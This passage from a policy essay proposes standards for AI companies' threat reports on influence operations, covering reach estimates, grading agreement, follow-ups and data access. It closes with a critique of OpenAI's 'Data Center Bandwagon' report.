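A journalist who had only the count might write "1,000 fake accounts banned in AI plot to sway airport vote". That headline would be equally accurate if the accounts had reached 200 people or 5 million. With the entry, the journalist could write "Fake accounts reached about 60,000 people before airport vote, a fifth of them because of AI", and add in the first paragraph that nobody had found evidence of changed votes.

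The estimate of 12,000 is still rough because people probably paid more attention to the airport as the vote approached. If genuine opponents' posts gained 10% more views over the same period, the firm would probably have reached about 53,000 people without AI, and the uplift would fall to about 7,000. The company should publish that comparison if the platform can supply it.

### Rules for the whole report

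A report also needs denominators, and Meta already publishes some for problems other than influence operations. Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Over the same period, the number of fake accounts it acted against rose 59%, from 692 million to 1.1 billion. A reader who saw only the enforcement actions would probably think the problem had grown much faster than Meta estimated. For influence operations in Europe, Meta gave only a count of one network in six months.

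A threat report should note changes in method next to the numbers they affect. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. The report should also state how long a period it covers. Meta's (2026) list of threat reports shows a move from quarterly to half-yearly editions, so a newer edition could describe more networks only because it covers more months.

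Companies should also decide how they will choose which cases to describe before they see the results. They could write full entries for every operation in Category Three or higher, every new technique and a few cases chosen at random, then give each remaining confirmed case one row in a table. A company that confirmed 40 operations and described 9 in detail would have to list the other 31 in the table.

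Two people should grade each case independently, at least one of them from outside the company, and the report should state how often they agreed. Suppose they grade 20 cases and agree on 14, or 70%. Some of that agreement could be luck. If each rater puts 40% of cases in Category One, 40% in Two and 20% in Three, they would agree on 36% of cases by chance (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

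κ = (0.70 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 0.53

The raters therefore achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which would be a reason to define the categories more clearly.

A follow-up after six months would catch operations that return and evidence that appears late. Meta saw the Russian campaign Doppelgänger stop suddenly on its services in late January 2026. It came back in March with posts aimed at Hungary's election. A company that checked after four weeks might have declared the campaign over. A follow-up can also change a grade. If a newspaper turned out to have quoted one of the airport posts in February, the operation would move to Category Four, and the company should publish the new grade beside the old one.

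Finally, researchers need data. In Smith and Thompson's survey of 53 people who worked on influence operations, 59% ranked poor access to company or government data as the biggest or second-biggest problem. Useful data needn't include private conversations. Patrick Warren told Jackson and Hendrix that the Clemson study of stories about Zelenskyy relied mostly on counts of posts. AI companies could provide a list of the public posts their models wrote and the date each group started using AI, which nobody else has. Researchers could then compare a group's AI-written posts with its other posts without guessing which were which.

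### Objections

Publicity can help operators, as Western press coverage helped the Social Design Agency. A low estimate of reach is less useful in an operator's sales pitch than a large number of accounts, but even a report that an operation failed can spread its name and slogans. For failed operations, a company could publish the row in the table without the name or screenshots, and send the details to the platforms and any people the operators targeted.

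Detailed reports may also teach operators how to avoid detection. Companies therefore have good reason to withhold the exact signals that exposed an operation, but "automated detection" is a sufficient answer in the field on how the company found the case. Most of the other fields concern results. Companies can also share more with trusted researchers than with the public. For example, Anthropic published a sample of the French advertising agency's fake news sites and made the full list available separately.

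Low grades could make officials complacent, especially if they read nothing else. Companies can reduce this risk by stating beside the grade how far the operation had got when it was disrupted and the most serious thing the operators were ready to do. A company can also give a case a low grade and still explain why it matters. OpenAI put the Tech and Tariffs operation in Category One and still wrote that an attack on a private company in an important industry "should raise concerns". If companies exaggerated every case, officials might stop believing the reports.

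Threat reports already estimate what would have happened without AI. One example is the statement that an operation would otherwise have needed a full office of staff, which nobody can check because it has no number or stated basis. The most serious objection to such estimates is that they are guesswork. EU DisinfoLab found that all six of the frameworks it compared involve some speculation about impact, because connecting a campaign to its consequences is so hard. The estimate of 48,000 people in the airport example could easily be wrong, but a critic can see where it came from and correct it. If a company has no earlier results, outage or similar group to compare with, it should write "unknown".

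### The Data Center Bandwagon case

A company that reports a case may have a commercial interest in how readers interpret it. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on Data Center Bandwagon, a Chinese operation that criticised the kind of data centres OpenAI's business needs. The operators probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write short comments and make comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Probably fake accounts on X posted them with links to real news stories. The operators also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad.

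OpenAI also published the entry separately as *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). Neither version has an impact heading or a Breakout category, though the Tech and Tariffs entry in the same report has both. The omission may be why news outlets disagreed about the rating. OpenAI writes that the content appeared on several platforms, which would mean Category Two, but its examples all come from X, which would suggest Category One.

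OpenAI said the case was significant because it showed Chinese operators testing arguments against AI infrastructure, "not because the operation appears to have shifted public opinion". It wanted to help other companies, governments and the public recognise similar attempts. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had seen a China-linked operation use its models in the debate over data centers. There was a precedent in another industry. In 2022, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), China ran fake accounts posing as Texans to encourage opposition to rare earth processing plants.

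These are reasonable grounds for publishing a failed operation, and OpenAI was clear that it failed. Ben Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that OpenAI had seen no signs of success (Brumfiel, 2026, *The theory taking the rich by storm*).

Some headlines gave a different impression, including Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) and Hawkins's *Fake Chinese Accounts Are Reportedly Poisoning Americans' Stance On Data Centers* (2026). The Bloomberg article itself said only that the accounts had tried to stir up opposition.

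Critics mainly worry that such reports make genuine opposition look foreign. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, argues that dissent is easier to dismiss once someone has tied it to a foreign government. Richards mainly criticises an analysis by the threat intelligence company Alethea that grouped fabricated content with foreign reposts of accurate American journalism. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", yet in that analysis it warned of stalled permits and projects too unpopular to finish. OpenAI's case raises a similar problem because the operators used true facts, as TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) notes in its headline, and deceived people about who was posting.

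Local opposition blocked or delayed American data centre projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to figures cited by The Next Web (2026). Brumfiel found that many of the wealthy people who blamed China for the opposition had invested in AI. One of them, Kevin O'Leary, accused two Utah organisations of working for the Chinese government against his data centre. He later said he had no evidence, and now faces a defamation lawsuit.

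These accusations predate OpenAI's report. O'Leary made his in May, and the chairman of a House committee asked for a briefing on foreign influence the week before OpenAI published. But a report from a well-known company can make an existing accusation seem better supported, even if the report's findings don't support it.

Independent evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion that the operation had little impact. In WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, an analyst at Graphika, which had followed the debate on several platforms for a year, said that Americans were leading it. She had seen no organised foreign campaign, apart from a network that occasionally mentioned American technology companies and some Facebook pages that may have existed only to make money. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites polls in which voters were evenly split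 over a nearby data centre in August 2025 but opposed one by 71% to 21% the following May. A change that large involves tens of millions of people, so a few comics with almost no engagement can't explain it.

The evidence therefore doesn't suggest that OpenAI exaggerated the operation's impact. OpenAI's choice and presentation of the case are easier to criticise. It devoted a separate report to two small operations, both hostile to American technology policy, and described AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership". That is an argument for the industry, and readers didn't need it to understand what the operators had done. A commentary at NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, makes the broader criticism that OpenAI's threat reporting draws attention to foreign propaganda while minimising other harms from its products.

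Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company would have reported an equally small operation that supported data centres. If it listed every confirmed operation about AI policy, whichever side the operators took, readers could check. For cases that affect its own business, OpenAI could also let an outside rater choose the category and write the summary of impact.
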